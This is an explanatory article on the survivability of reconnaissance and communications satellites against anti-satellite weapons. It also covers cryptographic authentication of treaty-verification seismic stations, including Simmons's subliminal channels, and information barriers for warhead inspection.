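Fetter also argued that reconnaissance satellites could become threatening in a nuclear war, because they might find the opponent's surviving forces and allow a second round of strikes. If Soviet leaders expected this, they would be less confident that their remaining missiles would survive, and would have more reason to fire them early or attack the satellites. He thought that if the United States did need reconnaissance pictures in wartime, it could use aircraft, or satellites that flew only part of an orbit.

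KENNEN scored 86 for full nuclear war, and the planners counted help in conducting such a war as a reason to protect the satellite. By Fetter's argument, though, some of that help would make the war more dangerous. The two positions are easier to reconcile in a crisis, when pictures can reassure leaders that the other side is not preparing to strike. A designer who accepted both might protect KENNEN against jamming and conventional interceptors but not pay to keep it working through a nuclear war.

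In a conventional war, Fetter's order almost reverses. Attack warning is irrelevant unless one side plans to use nuclear weapons, while reconnaissance, navigation, weather and battlefield communications all help in attacking enemy forces, so each side would want to keep its own satellites and destroy the other's. Fetter expected treaties, as an alternative to hardening, to work best for attack warning and communications, because both sides would be safer if those satellites survived.

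### What the government adopted

The government adopted some of the planners' principles, but the available record does not show whether anyone approved the $235 million programme.

The planners had proposed a national policy that military space systems have a level of survivability "commensurate with the missions and levels of conflict they support". President Carter's directive of May 1978, in the State Department's text, set a very similar requirement. It ordered the intelligence agencies to pursue survivability aggressively and to eliminate known deficiencies through gradual changes to their systems. The requirement may not have come from the planners, since Ford's order had already called for survivability "commensurate with mission needs". Carter's published text sets no budget or deadline.

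The case for early design also appears in later rules. Bennett quotes a 1984 Air Force regulation that required planners to consider survivability in a system's requirements and in the trade-offs behind its basic design. A 1987 Defense Department policy required that critical functions survive at "designated levels of conflict". These rules are good evidence of what officials wanted from Air Force and Defense Department systems, but not of what the National Reconnaissance Office changed on any particular satellite.

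Work on the American anti-satellite weapon seems to have moved faster than work on protecting satellites. In November 1976 Smith told Scowcroft that the White House's advisory panel had finished its report on the weapon on an accelerated schedule, as he had asked, and had put survivability in a separate part. An official paper published by the State Department shows that the Defense Department raised its planned spending on space defence for 1978 to 1982 from about $1 billion to $1.7 billion. Most of the increase went to a prototype of the weapon, which left less than $350 million of the new money for surveillance, tracking and survivability combined.

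In March 1977, five months after the planners finished, Cook told the senators that the office was taking action against the Soviet threat, but that its satellites were still "vulnerable to a technically sophisticated enemy".

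## Measuring what protection takes away from a satellite

The 1976 planners priced their basic protection programme at about $235 million. A designer also needs to know how much each measure reduces the satellite's ability to do its ordinary job. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) pointed out that apart from hiding, most ways of surviving an attack add mass in orbit, as fuel, shielding, decoys or spare satellites. A rocket can lift only so much, so a kilogram of protection takes the place of a kilogram of camera, antenna or fuel. Resisting jamming mostly lowers the data rate instead, and replacing one large satellite with several small ones makes images less sharp. Simple formulas give a good first estimate of many of these losses.

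### Moving out of the way

A satellite changes its orbit by firing propellant out of an engine. Engineers measure its ability to manoeuvre by the total change in speed it can make, called delta-v. The rocket equation gives this figure:

Δv = Isp × g × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here m₀ is the satellite's mass before the burn, m₁ is its mass afterwards, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Isp is the engine's specific impulse, which measures how much push it gets from each kilogram of propellant. A typical chemical engine manages about 300 seconds. Turning the equation round gives the propellant used:

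propellant = m₀ × (1 − e^(−Δv / (Isp × g)))

A 10,000 kg satellite needs about 334 kg of propellant, or 3.3% of its mass, for an extra 100 metres per second of velocity change. A change of 1,000 metres per second would use about 2,900 kg, and 2,000 metres per second would use nearly half the satellite's mass.

How far this moves the satellite depends on how much warning it gets. After a forward burn of 100 metres per second, a satellite in low orbit follows a longer path and falls about 1,100 km further behind its original schedule every hour. By Bennett's account, the target of a Soviet interceptor might have had a few hours' warning at best. With two hours' warning, it could have been more than 2,000 km from where the interceptor's crew first expected it.

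Modern missiles allow much less time. Burdette (2025), in *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space*, puts the flight time of a Chinese anti-satellite missile to low orbit at 5 to 15 minutes. Suppose the satellite has an engine with 400 newtons of thrust, about the weight of a 40 kg load. The engine would need 41 minutes to change the satellite's velocity by the full 100 metres per second, and it would shift the satellite less than 2 km in the first five minutes. An interceptor that steers towards its target could correct for that.

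A more powerful engine would help, but the interceptor has the advantage here too. The Office of Technology Assessment explained that a satellite needs roughly the same acceleration and delta-v as the interceptor to keep evading it. The interceptor's payload may be no heavier than a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, and making something that small agile is much cheaper than making a large telescope agile. Manoeuvre is more promising in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, because a missile takes several hours to get there.

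The satellite also loses observing time. If it starts in a circular orbit at 300 km, the burn raises the far side of the orbit to about 650 km, where its pictures show less than half as much detail. It also reaches its targets late, so it misses pictures that analysts had planned. Returning to the original orbit takes a second burn, which brings total propellant use to about 660 kg. The two burns would take about 80 minutes with the same engine, and the camera is unlikely to get sharp pictures while the engine runs. If the satellite spends one 90-minute orbit out of place between burns, the dodge disrupts nearly three hours of work, about an eighth of a day. Getting back onto the old timetable would take longer. Bennett adds that a satellite with solar panels has to retract them to manoeuvre, which leaves it with less power.

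An opponent can make a satellite waste propellant by launching something that only looks like an attack. A satellite carrying 2,000 kg of propellant can dodge and return about three times before the tank is empty. That propellant would otherwise have kept it in orbit longer, so an operator who responds to false alarms may shorten the satellite's life even if no one fires at it.

Electric thrusters use propellant more efficiently. At a specific impulse of 1,500 seconds, the same velocity change of 100 metres per second takes only 68 kg. But at a thrust of a quarter of a newton, the manoeuvre would last about 46 days. That might be fast enough to avoid a laser at a known site, but not a missile.

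Even avoiding lasers may not be practical. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a low satellite might pass within view of a given ground-based laser only every few days or weeks, and could avoid it completely until its fuel ran out. Bennett relayed a less hopeful judgement that four Soviet sites were spaced so that they had at least two chances a day against any low satellite. A satellite that stays out of a laser's view also cannot photograph the area around the laser, which may be what its owner most wants to see.

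### Getting a message through jamming

A jammer transmits noise to drown out a signal. One defence is to spread the signal over a much wider band of frequencies than the message needs, following a pattern that only the sender and the receiver know. The jammer then has to spread its power over the whole band or guess where the signal will be. The receiver knows the pattern, so it can gather the signal back together and reject most of the noise. The advantage this gives is called the processing gain:

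processing gain = bandwidth / data rate

Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels, calculated as ten times its base-10 logarithm. Ten decibels is a factor of ten, and thirty is a factor of a thousand.

A signal spread over one gigahertz has a processing gain of 1,000, or 30 decibels, at a million bits per second, and a gain of a million, or 60 decibels, at a thousand bits per second. Cutting the data rate a thousandfold therefore adds 30 decibels, so a jammer needs a thousand times more power to have the same effect. But a one-gigabit photograph then takes more than 11 days to send, instead of about 17 minutes.

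Milstar, a set of American military communications satellites first launched in 1994, shows this trade-off. Its designers wanted orders to get through even in a nuclear war. Its low-rate service carries between 75 and 2,400 bits per second on each channel. An order of 1,000 characters takes a little over three seconds at the top rate and under two minutes at the bottom, but the gigabit photograph would take nearly five days even at the top rate. The low-rate service is well suited to commanding nuclear forces but nearly useless for sending pictures from a satellite like KENNEN.

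Later Milstar satellites added a faster service that carries up to 1.544 million bits per second, about 640 times the top rate of the slow service. If both services spread their signals over the same bandwidth, the faster one has about 28 decibels less processing gain. Keeping both was sensible because commanders could send large files when jamming was light and still have a slow channel for the most important messages.

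The Office of Technology Assessment listed other ways to resist jamming: more transmitter power, larger antennas and wider bandwidth. It warned that extra power eventually becomes uneconomical and that spare bandwidth is scarce except at extremely high radio frequencies and optical frequencies. That scarcity helps explain why Milstar uses extremely high frequencies, which Giffen's *US Space System Survivability* (1982) had recommended for military satellites. Burdette adds antennas that receive signals from chosen directions and cancel interference from others. All of these measures can recover some of the lost data rate, but they make the equipment heavier, more complex or more expensive.

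Distance can overwhelm a large processing gain. GPS satellites are about 20,000 km up, while a jammer may be only 20 km from the receiver. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the two transmitters are equally powerful, the jammer's signal arrives a million times stronger. This 60-decibel advantage equals the entire processing gain of the slow signal in the gigahertz example.

*Military Specifications and Standards*, a guide for designers, warns that nuclear explosions can make signals fluctuate, absorb them, or black out a link completely. Transmitting more slowly helps a receiver pick out a weak signal, but it doesn't help during a blackout, because no signal arrives.

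### Shielding against radiation and lasers

RAND's *The Effects of High Altitude Nuclear Explosions on Non Military Satellites* (2025) estimates that a nuclear bomb of 110 kilotons or more exploded in low orbit would put up to about 20% of the satellites there at risk from the first burst of radiation. A bigger bomb would give those satellites a larger dose but would not reach any others, because the Earth shields the rest. The explosion would also leave behind electrons that could endanger many more satellites for months or years.

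Shielding is most useful against those electrons, because their damage builds up gradually and a satellite that tolerates a larger dose lasts longer. Shielding cannot save a satellite close to the explosion, but the Office of Technology Assessment still saw some value in it there, since an attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying hardened satellites would have to use at least one warhead on each.

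The shielding's weight depends almost entirely on what it has to stop. The same report covers a proposed weapon that would fire a beam of hydrogen atoms to damage a satellite's electronics. Atoms with an energy of 50 million electron volts can pass through about a centimetre of aluminium. At 800 million, which an accelerator at Los Alamos had already reached, they can pass through about a metre.

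Suppose the 10,000 kg satellite has a surface of 50 square metres. Covering it with a centimetre of aluminium would add 1,350 kg, or 13.5% of the satellite's mass. A metre of aluminium would add 135,000 kg, more than thirteen times the satellite's mass. A single percentage for the mass of shielding therefore means very little without the type of radiation and the dose the satellite must survive.

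Designers can make the circuits more resistant to radiation instead, but this reduces computing power. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that Sandia National Laboratories had made a hardened copy of Intel's 8085, an 8-bit chip that was about nine years old by then. The copy could withstand a radiation dose of 100,000 grays. Sandia was also planning a more capable 32-bit chip that would survive a tenth of that dose. Many satellites of the time relied on circuits thousands of times more fragile than either chip. Designers had to choose between a faster modern chip and the highest radiation tolerance until a chip offered both.

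Hardening against lasers can be better value, depending on the satellite's orbit. Fetter estimated that making a satellite ten times as resistant to lasers would take about 10% of its cost. Because the laser energy reaching each square centimetre falls with the square of distance, that hardening cuts the laser's effective range to about a third.

Bennett put the damage threshold of most space systems at between 0.4 and 2 kilojoules per square centimetre, and described a hypothetical 25-megawatt laser that could deliver 20 kilojoules at 400 km. With the same exposure time and no losses along the way, this laser could damage a satellite with a threshold of 2 kilojoules out to about 1,260 km. Hardening the satellite tenfold would reduce that range to 400 km. This would protect a satellite that stayed 800 km from the laser, but not one that passed within 300 km.

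These figures apply to the satellite's structure. Its camera is harder to protect because it has to let light in. Burdette lists filters and shutters among the defences, but a closed shutter blocks the picture as well as the laser, and a filter also removes useful light of the laser's colour. A laser can dazzle the camera only from within its field of view, and can hide only the area around it. Solar panels are another weak point. Bennett rated them low for resistance to both lasers and nuclear weapons, and the Office of Technology Assessment suggested not relying on them if a satellite had to withstand nuclear effects.

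Experts give different accounts of what nuclear hardening costs. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2010 that people overestimated the cost of hardening military systems. Aviation Week's *DOD seen misinformed on cost of hardening space systems* reported a similar view from R.C. Webb of the Defense Nuclear Agency, at a time when the Soviet Union had collapsed and the Pentagon was reluctant to pay for hardening. Webb's agency specialised in nuclear effects, so a sceptic might want cost data before accepting his view. For commercial satellites, HSToday's *RAND*, a summary of the 2025 study, says that no commercially viable hardening exists. These claims are compatible because a government may accept a modest addition to the price of a satellite it needs in a nuclear war, while a company would be paying for protection that its customers are unlikely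 to value.

### Many small satellites in place of a few large ones

An owner can also spread the work over more satellites, so that losing one matters less. For photography, the main loss comes from diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through an opening. No amount of focusing can remove it. The smallest detail that a perfect telescope can separate on the ground is about:

detail = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude / mirror diameter

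Compare one large telescope with sixteen small ones, all at 300 km and using visible light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres:

| | One 2.4 m mirror | Sixteen 0.6 m mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Total mirror area | 4.5 square metres | 4.5 square metres |
| Smallest detail | 8 cm | 34 cm |
| Share lost if one satellite fails | All | One-sixteenth |

The sixteen small mirrors collect as much light in total as the large one, but each picture is only a quarter as sharp. Taking more pictures does not make up for this, because no single mirror is wide enough to separate the finer details. Flying lower is not an option either. To match the large telescope, the small ones would have to orbit at 75 km, where the atmosphere would bring them down almost at once. (These are also best-case figures, since haze and vibration blur real pictures further.)

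The owner gains more frequent coverage. A satellite in low orbit sees only a small part of the Earth at a time, so sixteen well-spaced satellites can look at the same place far more often than one. For some jobs this matters more than sharpness. Burdette cites an estimate that pictures with a resolution of 5 metres are enough to detect and identify Chinese warships. Planet Labs, an American company, gets 3 to 5 metres from a satellite that weighs only 5 kg, compared with 13,600 kg for HEXAGON. An analyst who has to check the details of a missile for a treaty would still want the sharper pictures from the large mirror.

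In *Survivability Analysis of a Small Satellite Constellation*, Hanlon (2019) proposed a hypothetical constellation that would cost $36 million, plus $50 million to launch, in place of a $300 million satellite, and expected it to provide similar capability. That may be true for finding ships or following troop movements, but if the small satellites carry much smaller mirrors at a similar height, diffraction would prevent them from taking the sharpest photographs.

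Small satellites also make other protections cheaper. The Office of Technology Assessment thought decoys were the only passive defence likely to work against every type of anti-satellite weapon, but would probably be economical only if both decoys and real satellites were light and inexpensive. It was more doubtful about keeping replacements on the ground, because an enemy who could destroy the first satellite could probably destroy its replacement too.

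### How the United States mixes the two

The United States has kept its large satellites and is adding many small ones. Burdette counted 335 American military satellites and 7,357 commercial ones in orbit in 2024. Nearly all the commercial ones were SpaceX communications satellites. The armed forces had announced plans for at least 489 small satellites, mostly for communications and missile tracking, but part of the programme was running late. The intelligence agencies said they had launched about a hundred new imaging satellites in 2023 and 2024.

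GPS still relies on a few dozen large satellites in medium orbit, and some military communications satellites are in geostationary orbit. Companies offer good substitutes for communications and imaging but less for navigation, partly because the government provides GPS for free. The military plans to have its own small navigation satellites as a backup.

Relying on commercial satellites has its own drawbacks. Troops need compatible terminals, and the government needs agreements that guarantee access during a war. A company can also save money by neglecting computer security, which leaves its military customers exposed.

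### How constellations hold up under attack

Burdette studied what would happen to American satellites if China attacked them while invading Taiwan. He asked which satellites each weapon could reach, how many it could attack, and how quickly. He concluded that China could probably degrade but not deny American access to space in any given type of mission. Small groups of large, expensive satellites in low orbit were in the most danger.

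Missiles are a poor weapon against a large constellation. Burdette estimated that one of SpaceX's Starlink satellites costs between $2 million and $5.6 million including launch, while a Chinese anti-satellite missile might cost $5 million to $11 million. At ten successful attacks a day, China would need almost two years to destroy SpaceX's satellites alone. The attacks would also create debris that could hit China's own satellites.

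An attacker could cause trouble without destroying every satellite. But satellites in low orbit circle the whole Earth, so China would have to destroy satellites throughout the constellation to open a permanent gap over Taiwan. Shooting down only those overhead at the time would not be enough.

Other weapons run into limits of number and speed:

- Lasers can attack only one satellite at a time. Researchers have identified five Chinese sites that may have them.
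- Jammers are reusable and leave no debris, but about eleven Starlink satellites are in view of Taiwan at any moment. China would need several jammers in each area to follow them.
- Fewer than a dozen Chinese satellites had shown the kind of manoeuvres best suited to attacking another satellite in orbit. One of them took four to six days to tow a broken satellite out of the way.

Having more satellites gives much less protection when a single attack can affect many of them. For example, adding satellites to a constellation does not make a cyberattack on its control network harder. As with the pumps that share a flaw, the owner needs independence, which here means several networks run by different companies or countries. Russia successfully attacked the satellite company Viasat in 2022, but later attacks on SpaceX and others have achieved little.

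A nuclear explosion is the other exception. Setting one off would mean starting a nuclear war, and Burdette found little evidence that China was seriously considering it. RAND warns that if one did happen, the trapped electrons might make it impractical to replace the lost satellites quickly, since the new ones would fly into the same radiation.

Burdette's conclusion is convincing for large communications constellations but less certain elsewhere. The number of Chinese missiles is not public, and he estimated their price from that of a similar missile. China could also use its missiles on the large satellites and jam or dazzle the small ones, which have weaker defences. His optimism depends on the United States continuing to invest in resilient satellites and in alternatives on the ground.

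Those alternatives affect how much resilience the satellites need. Burdette found that American forces depended far more on some access to space than on uncontested access. Submarines near Taiwan could find and sink ships with little help from satellites, while long-range missiles might miss their targets if GPS failed completely. Losing only some GPS satellites would cause temporary gaps in coverage, which the forces could often work around.

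### Which costs have fallen

The biggest change since the Cold War is in launch costs, which Burdette reports fell roughly tenfold in about a decade. In early 2025 SpaceX advertised a shared launch to low orbit at $3.25 million for 500 kg, or about $6,500 per kilogram. At that rate, launching the 334 kg of propellant for a single dodge would cost around $2.2 million. This estimate is rough because a 10,000 kg satellite would need its own rocket, but it suggests that extra fuel is no longer a large expense for a satellite worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

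Replacement has become faster too. By 2023 the record time from order to launch was 27 hours, according to Burdette, compared with the 40 days or more that the 1976 planners expected. The normal wait is longer, and the 27 hours do not include the time needed to build the satellite. Smaller electronics also allow satellites weighing a few kilograms to do useful work.

Physics determines the other losses. Cheaper launches let an owner buy more fuel, but with the same type of engine, each 100 metres per second of speed change still takes the same share of the satellite's mass. Better electronics can handle a wider band, but within a given band a higher data rate still leaves less processing gain. A small mirror still can't resolve as much detail as a large one at the same height and wavelength. The owner has to settle these trade-offs before launch. Giffen argued that protection also has to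 be paid for at the start, and expected money to be the largest obstacle.

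## Authenticating data from a sensor in the other side's territory

A reconnaissance satellite is out of the opponent's reach most of the time, but verifying some treaties requires an instrument on the opponent's soil. An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the earth much as an earthquake does, and seismometers can record even a small explosion. According to *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban in 1977 and suspended them in 1980. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on unattended seismic stations that could monitor compliance with such a ban from inside the other country.

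The host is the country where the seismic station stands, and the monitor is the country that relies on the station's readings. The monitor fears that the host will forge the data, perhaps by playing back a recording of quiet ground while testing a bomb. The host fears that the station will send out more than seismic readings, since a foreign government designed it and could have put other instruments inside.

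An ordinary scientific seismometer addresses neither fear because its designers assumed benign conditions. It may add a few check digits to detect accidental errors, but anyone who falsifies the data can compute matching digits. The host also has no proof that the instrument transmits only its readings.

In arms control, authentication is the process by which the monitoring side gains confidence in the equipment, and certification is the process by which the host gains it (Brotz 2019, *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*).

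### Encrypting everything

Gustavus Simmons, a Sandia mathematician, had earlier led the group that developed the first electromechanical locks for American nuclear weapons, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*. He described in a series of papers how the station designs evolved over nearly two decades. He assumed that the sensor itself was sound, so the host could cheat only by forging, altering or replaying its data.

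The simplest idea is to encrypt all the data with a secret key that only the station and the monitor hold, but encryption alone does not stop forgery. Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, gave the example of someone who sends a broker one word, "buy" or "sell". They have secretly tossed a coin beforehand to decide whether the word has its usual meaning or the opposite. An eavesdropper learns nothing about the order from the word, but can swap it for the other word and be certain that the broker will do the wrong thing.

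The message therefore needs extra content that the receiver expects and a forger cannot produce. In another of Simmons's examples, each message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros, and the sender encrypts all 64 bits together. If the host changes the encrypted message, the decrypted result will almost certainly not end in 16 zeros. The host has a one in 65,536 chance of guessing successfully, and each additional zero halves that chance.

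Encrypting the sensor's messages protects the monitor well and requires only a few more bits per message and a key that must be kept secret. But the host then has a foreign station on its territory sending messages the host cannot read, which gives it good reason to refuse the station.

### Readable data with a secret-key code

The next design leaves the readings unencrypted and adds a short code calculated from the readings and a secret key. The host can read the data, but if it changes them, the code will no longer match.

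The host still has to check that the code contains nothing extra. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained that with a single secret key, the host can do this only after the message has gone, when the monitor hands over the key and the host can confirm that the message held what it should. The host cannot have the key earlier, because anyone who can check a code with a secret key can also make one. Until the key arrives, the host has to trust the monitor, and Simmons thought the risk might be unacceptable if the message was very long.

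Disputes are a bigger problem. Suppose the monitor accuses the host of a nuclear test and shows other governments a record with a valid code. The host can reply that the monitor made up the record, since the monitor has the key too. The other governments cannot tell who is lying. Simmons (1986), in *The Practice of Authentication*, called a legitimate receiver who forges messages a particularly difficult opponent.

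The design also needs a steady supply of fresh keys, because a key is useless once the host knows it, and an unattended station has nobody to guard its keys. American forces kept comparable secret codes in sealed packets and generally under two-person control, which Simmons said limited where they could use the codes.

### Public-key signatures

With public-key cryptography, the station signs each message with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Knowing the public key does not help anyone sign messages.

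With public-key authentication, the host can check every message before passing it on, instead of having to trust it for a time. Other governments can check it too, which matters most for a treaty with many members, because with a shared secret key every member able to check the data could also forge them. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for such treaties.

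Public-key signatures take more computing. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a Sandia module that used a separate signal-processing chip to help compute them. The private key also has to stay in a box on the host's territory for years.

A public-key signature shows only that somebody with the private key signed the message. If the monitor built the station and kept a copy of the key, it could still forge data showing a nuclear test and blame the host.

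Simmons proposed joining two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) claimed that an undetectable forgery would then require all the parties to collude. Suppose the host and the monitor each install a signing unit, and a reading counts only if it carries both signatures. Each would need the other's key to forge a reading, so the monitor cannot fabricate evidence against the host, and the host cannot hide a test by forging quiet readings.

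This scheme requires building, protecting and maintaining a second unit. The host could also stop the data by letting its own unit fail, although the monitor would notice that the data had stopped. Simmons called the result a complete technical solution, which is fair only under his assumption that the sensor's readings are true, since a false reading can still carry two valid signatures.

### Hidden bits in a valid signature

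A host that reads every message and checks every signature can still miss hidden information. Suppose each reading has two valid encrypted forms, and the public key decrypts both to that reading. The station can send the first form to mean 0 and the second to mean 1. The host decrypts whichever form it receives, finds the reading it expected and lets the message through. The monitor, who knows how the station makes each form, learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

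In this version, a monitor that cheats weakens its own protection against forgery, because each hidden bit replaces a check bit. If the monitor used 10 of the 16 check bits in the earlier example to carry secrets, the host's chance of forging a message would rise from one in 65,536 to one in 64.

Digital signatures removed that price. In a scheme by the cryptographer Taher ElGamal, the signed message is three times as long as the original. By Simmons's count, one third carries the message, another third's worth of bits protects it, and the rest is spare. The scheme works with remainders after division by a prime number p:

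- The signer has a private key u and publishes p, a base w, and k = wᵘ (mod p).
- To sign a message m, the signer picks a random number r, calculates x = wʳ (mod p), and finds the y for which m = ux + ry (mod p − 1).
- Anyone can check that wᵐ = kˣ × xʸ (mod p).

Simmons replaced the random number r with a secret message. A receiver who knows u can recover the message by computing r = (m − ux) / y (mod p − 1), while everyone else sees an ordinary signature.

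For example, let p = 23, w = 5 and u = 7, so that k = 17. The open message is 10 and the hidden one is 9. The signer gets x = 11 and y = 17. Both sides of the public check equal 9, so the signature is valid. The secret receiver calculates (10 − 77) / 17 (mod 22), where dividing by 17 is the same as multiplying by 13, and recovers the hidden message, 9.

Real systems use enormous primes, and the hidden message can be about as long as the open one. The signer has to pad a short secret with random digits, since otherwise the host could try every possible value of r. Done properly, Simmons argued, detecting the channel is as hard as breaking the signature scheme. (A second scheme he used, which he considered more practical, lasted only a week after his talk before another mathematician broke it.)

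The secret receiver in this version needs the private key, so it could also forge signatures. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), a summary of Simmons's later work, reports that a newer American signature standard allowed hidden channels whose receiver does not need the key. Keeping the private key from the monitor therefore does not rule out hidden messages.

### Ten bits and a thousand missile shelters

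How much a hidden channel matters depends on what secret information the equipment can access. A seismic station with no other instruments could leak few secrets. Simmons found the hidden channel in a scheme where the equipment was much closer to something secret, and ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells his account.

In the late 1970s American planners considered moving 100 long-range missiles, along with dummies, among 1,000 launch sites, so that a Soviet attacker would have to aim at all 1,000. The Soviet Union would need to confirm that there were no more than 100 missiles without learning where they were. Each site would have a sealed unit containing sensors to detect a missile and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. When the Soviets sent a query, the unit would return "missile" or "no missile" with a cryptographic checksum. The Americans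 would pass on all 1,000 answers without revealing which site each came from.

A module that could identify its site could reveal the location with very few bits hidden in the data the Americans passed on to the Soviet Union. One bit would narrow 1,000 sites to 500, and five bits to about 31. Ten bits allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 values, enough to give every site its own number. The Soviet Union could then aim at the 100 occupied sites and ignore the other 900.

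The module could also easily hide ten bits in a signature by trying new random numbers until the signature's last ten bits matched a secret pattern, which would take about a thousand attempts on average.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which had helped to develop the scheme, accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. One way is to use a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, so the module can't choose between signatures. The module could still signal by answering late or not at all, so the Americans would also have to control the timing.

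The United States never used the system, and Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than to the flaw. He wrote his account about twenty years later, partly from notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog thought he had named the wrong missile, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on which missile it was.

### What a sealed enclosure can show

Every design so far fails if the host gets the station's private key, because the host can then sign false data that will pass every check. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, call such systems brittle. They warn that a sophisticated opponent with physical access to a device may well get past its protection. The host has years of such access to an unattended station.

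Designers put the electronics in an enclosure that reveals tampering, for example with a switch that trips when someone opens it. The units in the missile scheme were also to have self-destruct mechanisms. An enclosure that reacts to every disturbance would be a nuisance, especially at a seismic station, which has to survive earthquakes. Tamper detection also makes repairs harder, because the switch trips whether a technician or an intruder opens the box.

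An intact enclosure is evidence that nobody has altered the equipment since it was sealed, but the equipment could already have been rigged by then. Writing about equipment for inspecting secret objects, Tolk (2007) warned in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* about a "hidden switch" that makes a device behave correctly in tests and give false results in use, so performance testing will not find it.

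Tolk's other measures are meant to catch the problem earlier. Buyers can purchase parts anonymously, so that an opponent does not know which ones to alter. Inspectors can compare parts with a trusted copy using X-rays or microscopes. They can also take apart randomly chosen units, which are not used again.

Random selection works much better against widespread cheating than against a single rigged device. Taking apart three of ten units, which inspectors then can't use, gives them about a 92% chance of finding at least one rigged unit when five are rigged, but only a 30% chance when one is.

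An intact enclosure does not prove that the sensor is measuring the right thing, because the host could disturb the ground around it without touching the enclosure. The best check is a separate set of readings from somewhere the host does not control.

### What went into service

The 1977 talks produced no treaty that would have put the early stations into use. Sandia kept developing the equipment. *Seismic Data Authenticator* (1997), a mailing-list notice, mentions a 1992 report on a third-generation device for a portable seismic system. According to the notice, the report describes algorithms supplied by the NSA as deficient. A mailing list is weak evidence for that criticism, and a finished design does not prove that anyone installed the device abroad.

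Signed data went into service in the International Monitoring System, the worldwide network built for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The network operates although the treaty has not entered into force. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* explains that a station needs data authentication to be certified for the network.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the system's data are protected. Each station creates its keys inside a security token and sends out only the public one, which makes it harder for anyone to keep a copy of the private key. Locked vaults or cabinets have intrusion switches, and the seismic data stream includes the state of the switch. Operators must also sign the commands they send to a station, because an intruder could otherwise change its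 settings without touching the data. Analysts watch for sudden changes in background readings and compare signals with those from other stations, which helps them find false readings that can't be detected from a signature.

The network's data centre does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. This keeps out forgeries, but it also excludes genuine readings whenever the signing equipment malfunctions. A reviewer should ask how often that happens, because a scientist studying earthquakes would usually rather have an unsigned reading than none.

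### Protection for one side as an attack on the other

The monitor wants a sealed box so that the host cannot steal its key, but the seal also prevents the host from checking for hidden instruments. The host wants to control the equipment after certifying it, and Tolk's procedures would then allow only trusted personnel unsupervised access. If the host chooses those personnel, they are the people the monitor fears. When two parties distrust each other, a measure that protects one may be an attack on the other, or may help conceal an attack.

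Engineers can ease the conflict by making the equipment simple and opening its design to both sides. Tolk wanted all source code to be available for inspection and authentication to be built in from the first concept. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data Through the use of Secret and Public* (2014) describes a device, then under development, that would let the host review data and black out parts before release. The monitor would have to accept seeing less data but could still trust the rest.

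Reviewers also need to examine each protection from the other side's point of view. According to ScienceBlogs, all the experts had approved the missile scheme before it reached Sandia, whose job was to help with the hardware. Simmons found the flaw by asking what a Soviet designer could do with the module that was supposed to reassure Moscow.

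## Inspecting warheads and AI chips without exposing their secrets

Seismic readings are not secret, so a host can let the monitor see all of them. A nuclear warhead is harder to inspect because the measurements that would best prove it genuine would also reveal how it works.

A gamma-ray spectrometer, for example, measures the energies of gamma rays. Each radioactive isotope gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies. When a ray hits the detector, often a crystal of sodium iodide, it makes a flash whose brightness depends on the ray's energy. The electronics sort the flashes by brightness into about a thousand channels and count how many fall into each. In a friendly laboratory, a physicist can use the resulting graph, called a spectrum, to see which isotopes are present, estimate how much material there is, and notice if the detector is malfunctioning.

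The same graph for a warhead would give a foreign weapons designer clues about its materials and their arrangement. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that leaked details, such as how much explosive power a design gets from its mass, could help other countries build or improve weapons. Washington and Moscow mostly avoided the problem in their treaties by dismantling missiles and bombers instead of warheads. No state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another, so nobody has used the equipment described here for its intended job.

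### From a spectrum to a yes or no

An information barrier takes the secret measurement but releases only an agreed, non-secret result. For a piece of plutonium from a warhead, it might work like this:

1. The two sides agree on the tests beforehand. Suppose the object must contain at least 500 grams of plutonium, with less than one atom of plutonium-240 for every ten of plutonium-239. Weapons designers prefer plutonium with little of the heavier isotope.
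2. The host brings the object in a closed container and places it next to the detectors.
3. The detectors record a gamma-ray spectrum and count neutrons. These data stay inside a shielded enclosure.
4. A computer in the enclosure works out the ratio of the isotopes from the spectrum, then combines it with the neutron count to estimate the mass.
5. The computer compares both results with the thresholds. A green light comes on if the object passes both tests, and a red light if it fails either.
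6. The equipment erases the data.

Real designs usually release only one to six bits, according to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). One bit is a yes or no, and six bits can distinguish at most 64 results.

### Attribute tests and reference warheads

The example above is an attribute test, which checks whether an object has certain agreed properties and needs no genuine warhead for comparison. But the thresholds cannot be secret, so the host will want them loose, and a loose test is easier to cheat. A host could put 600 grams of suitable plutonium in a can, get a green light, and keep the warhead.

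Inspectors can instead compare the object with a reference warhead, sometimes called a template or "golden copy". A fake then has to match a real weapon in everything the instrument measures, which is much harder than passing two loose thresholds.

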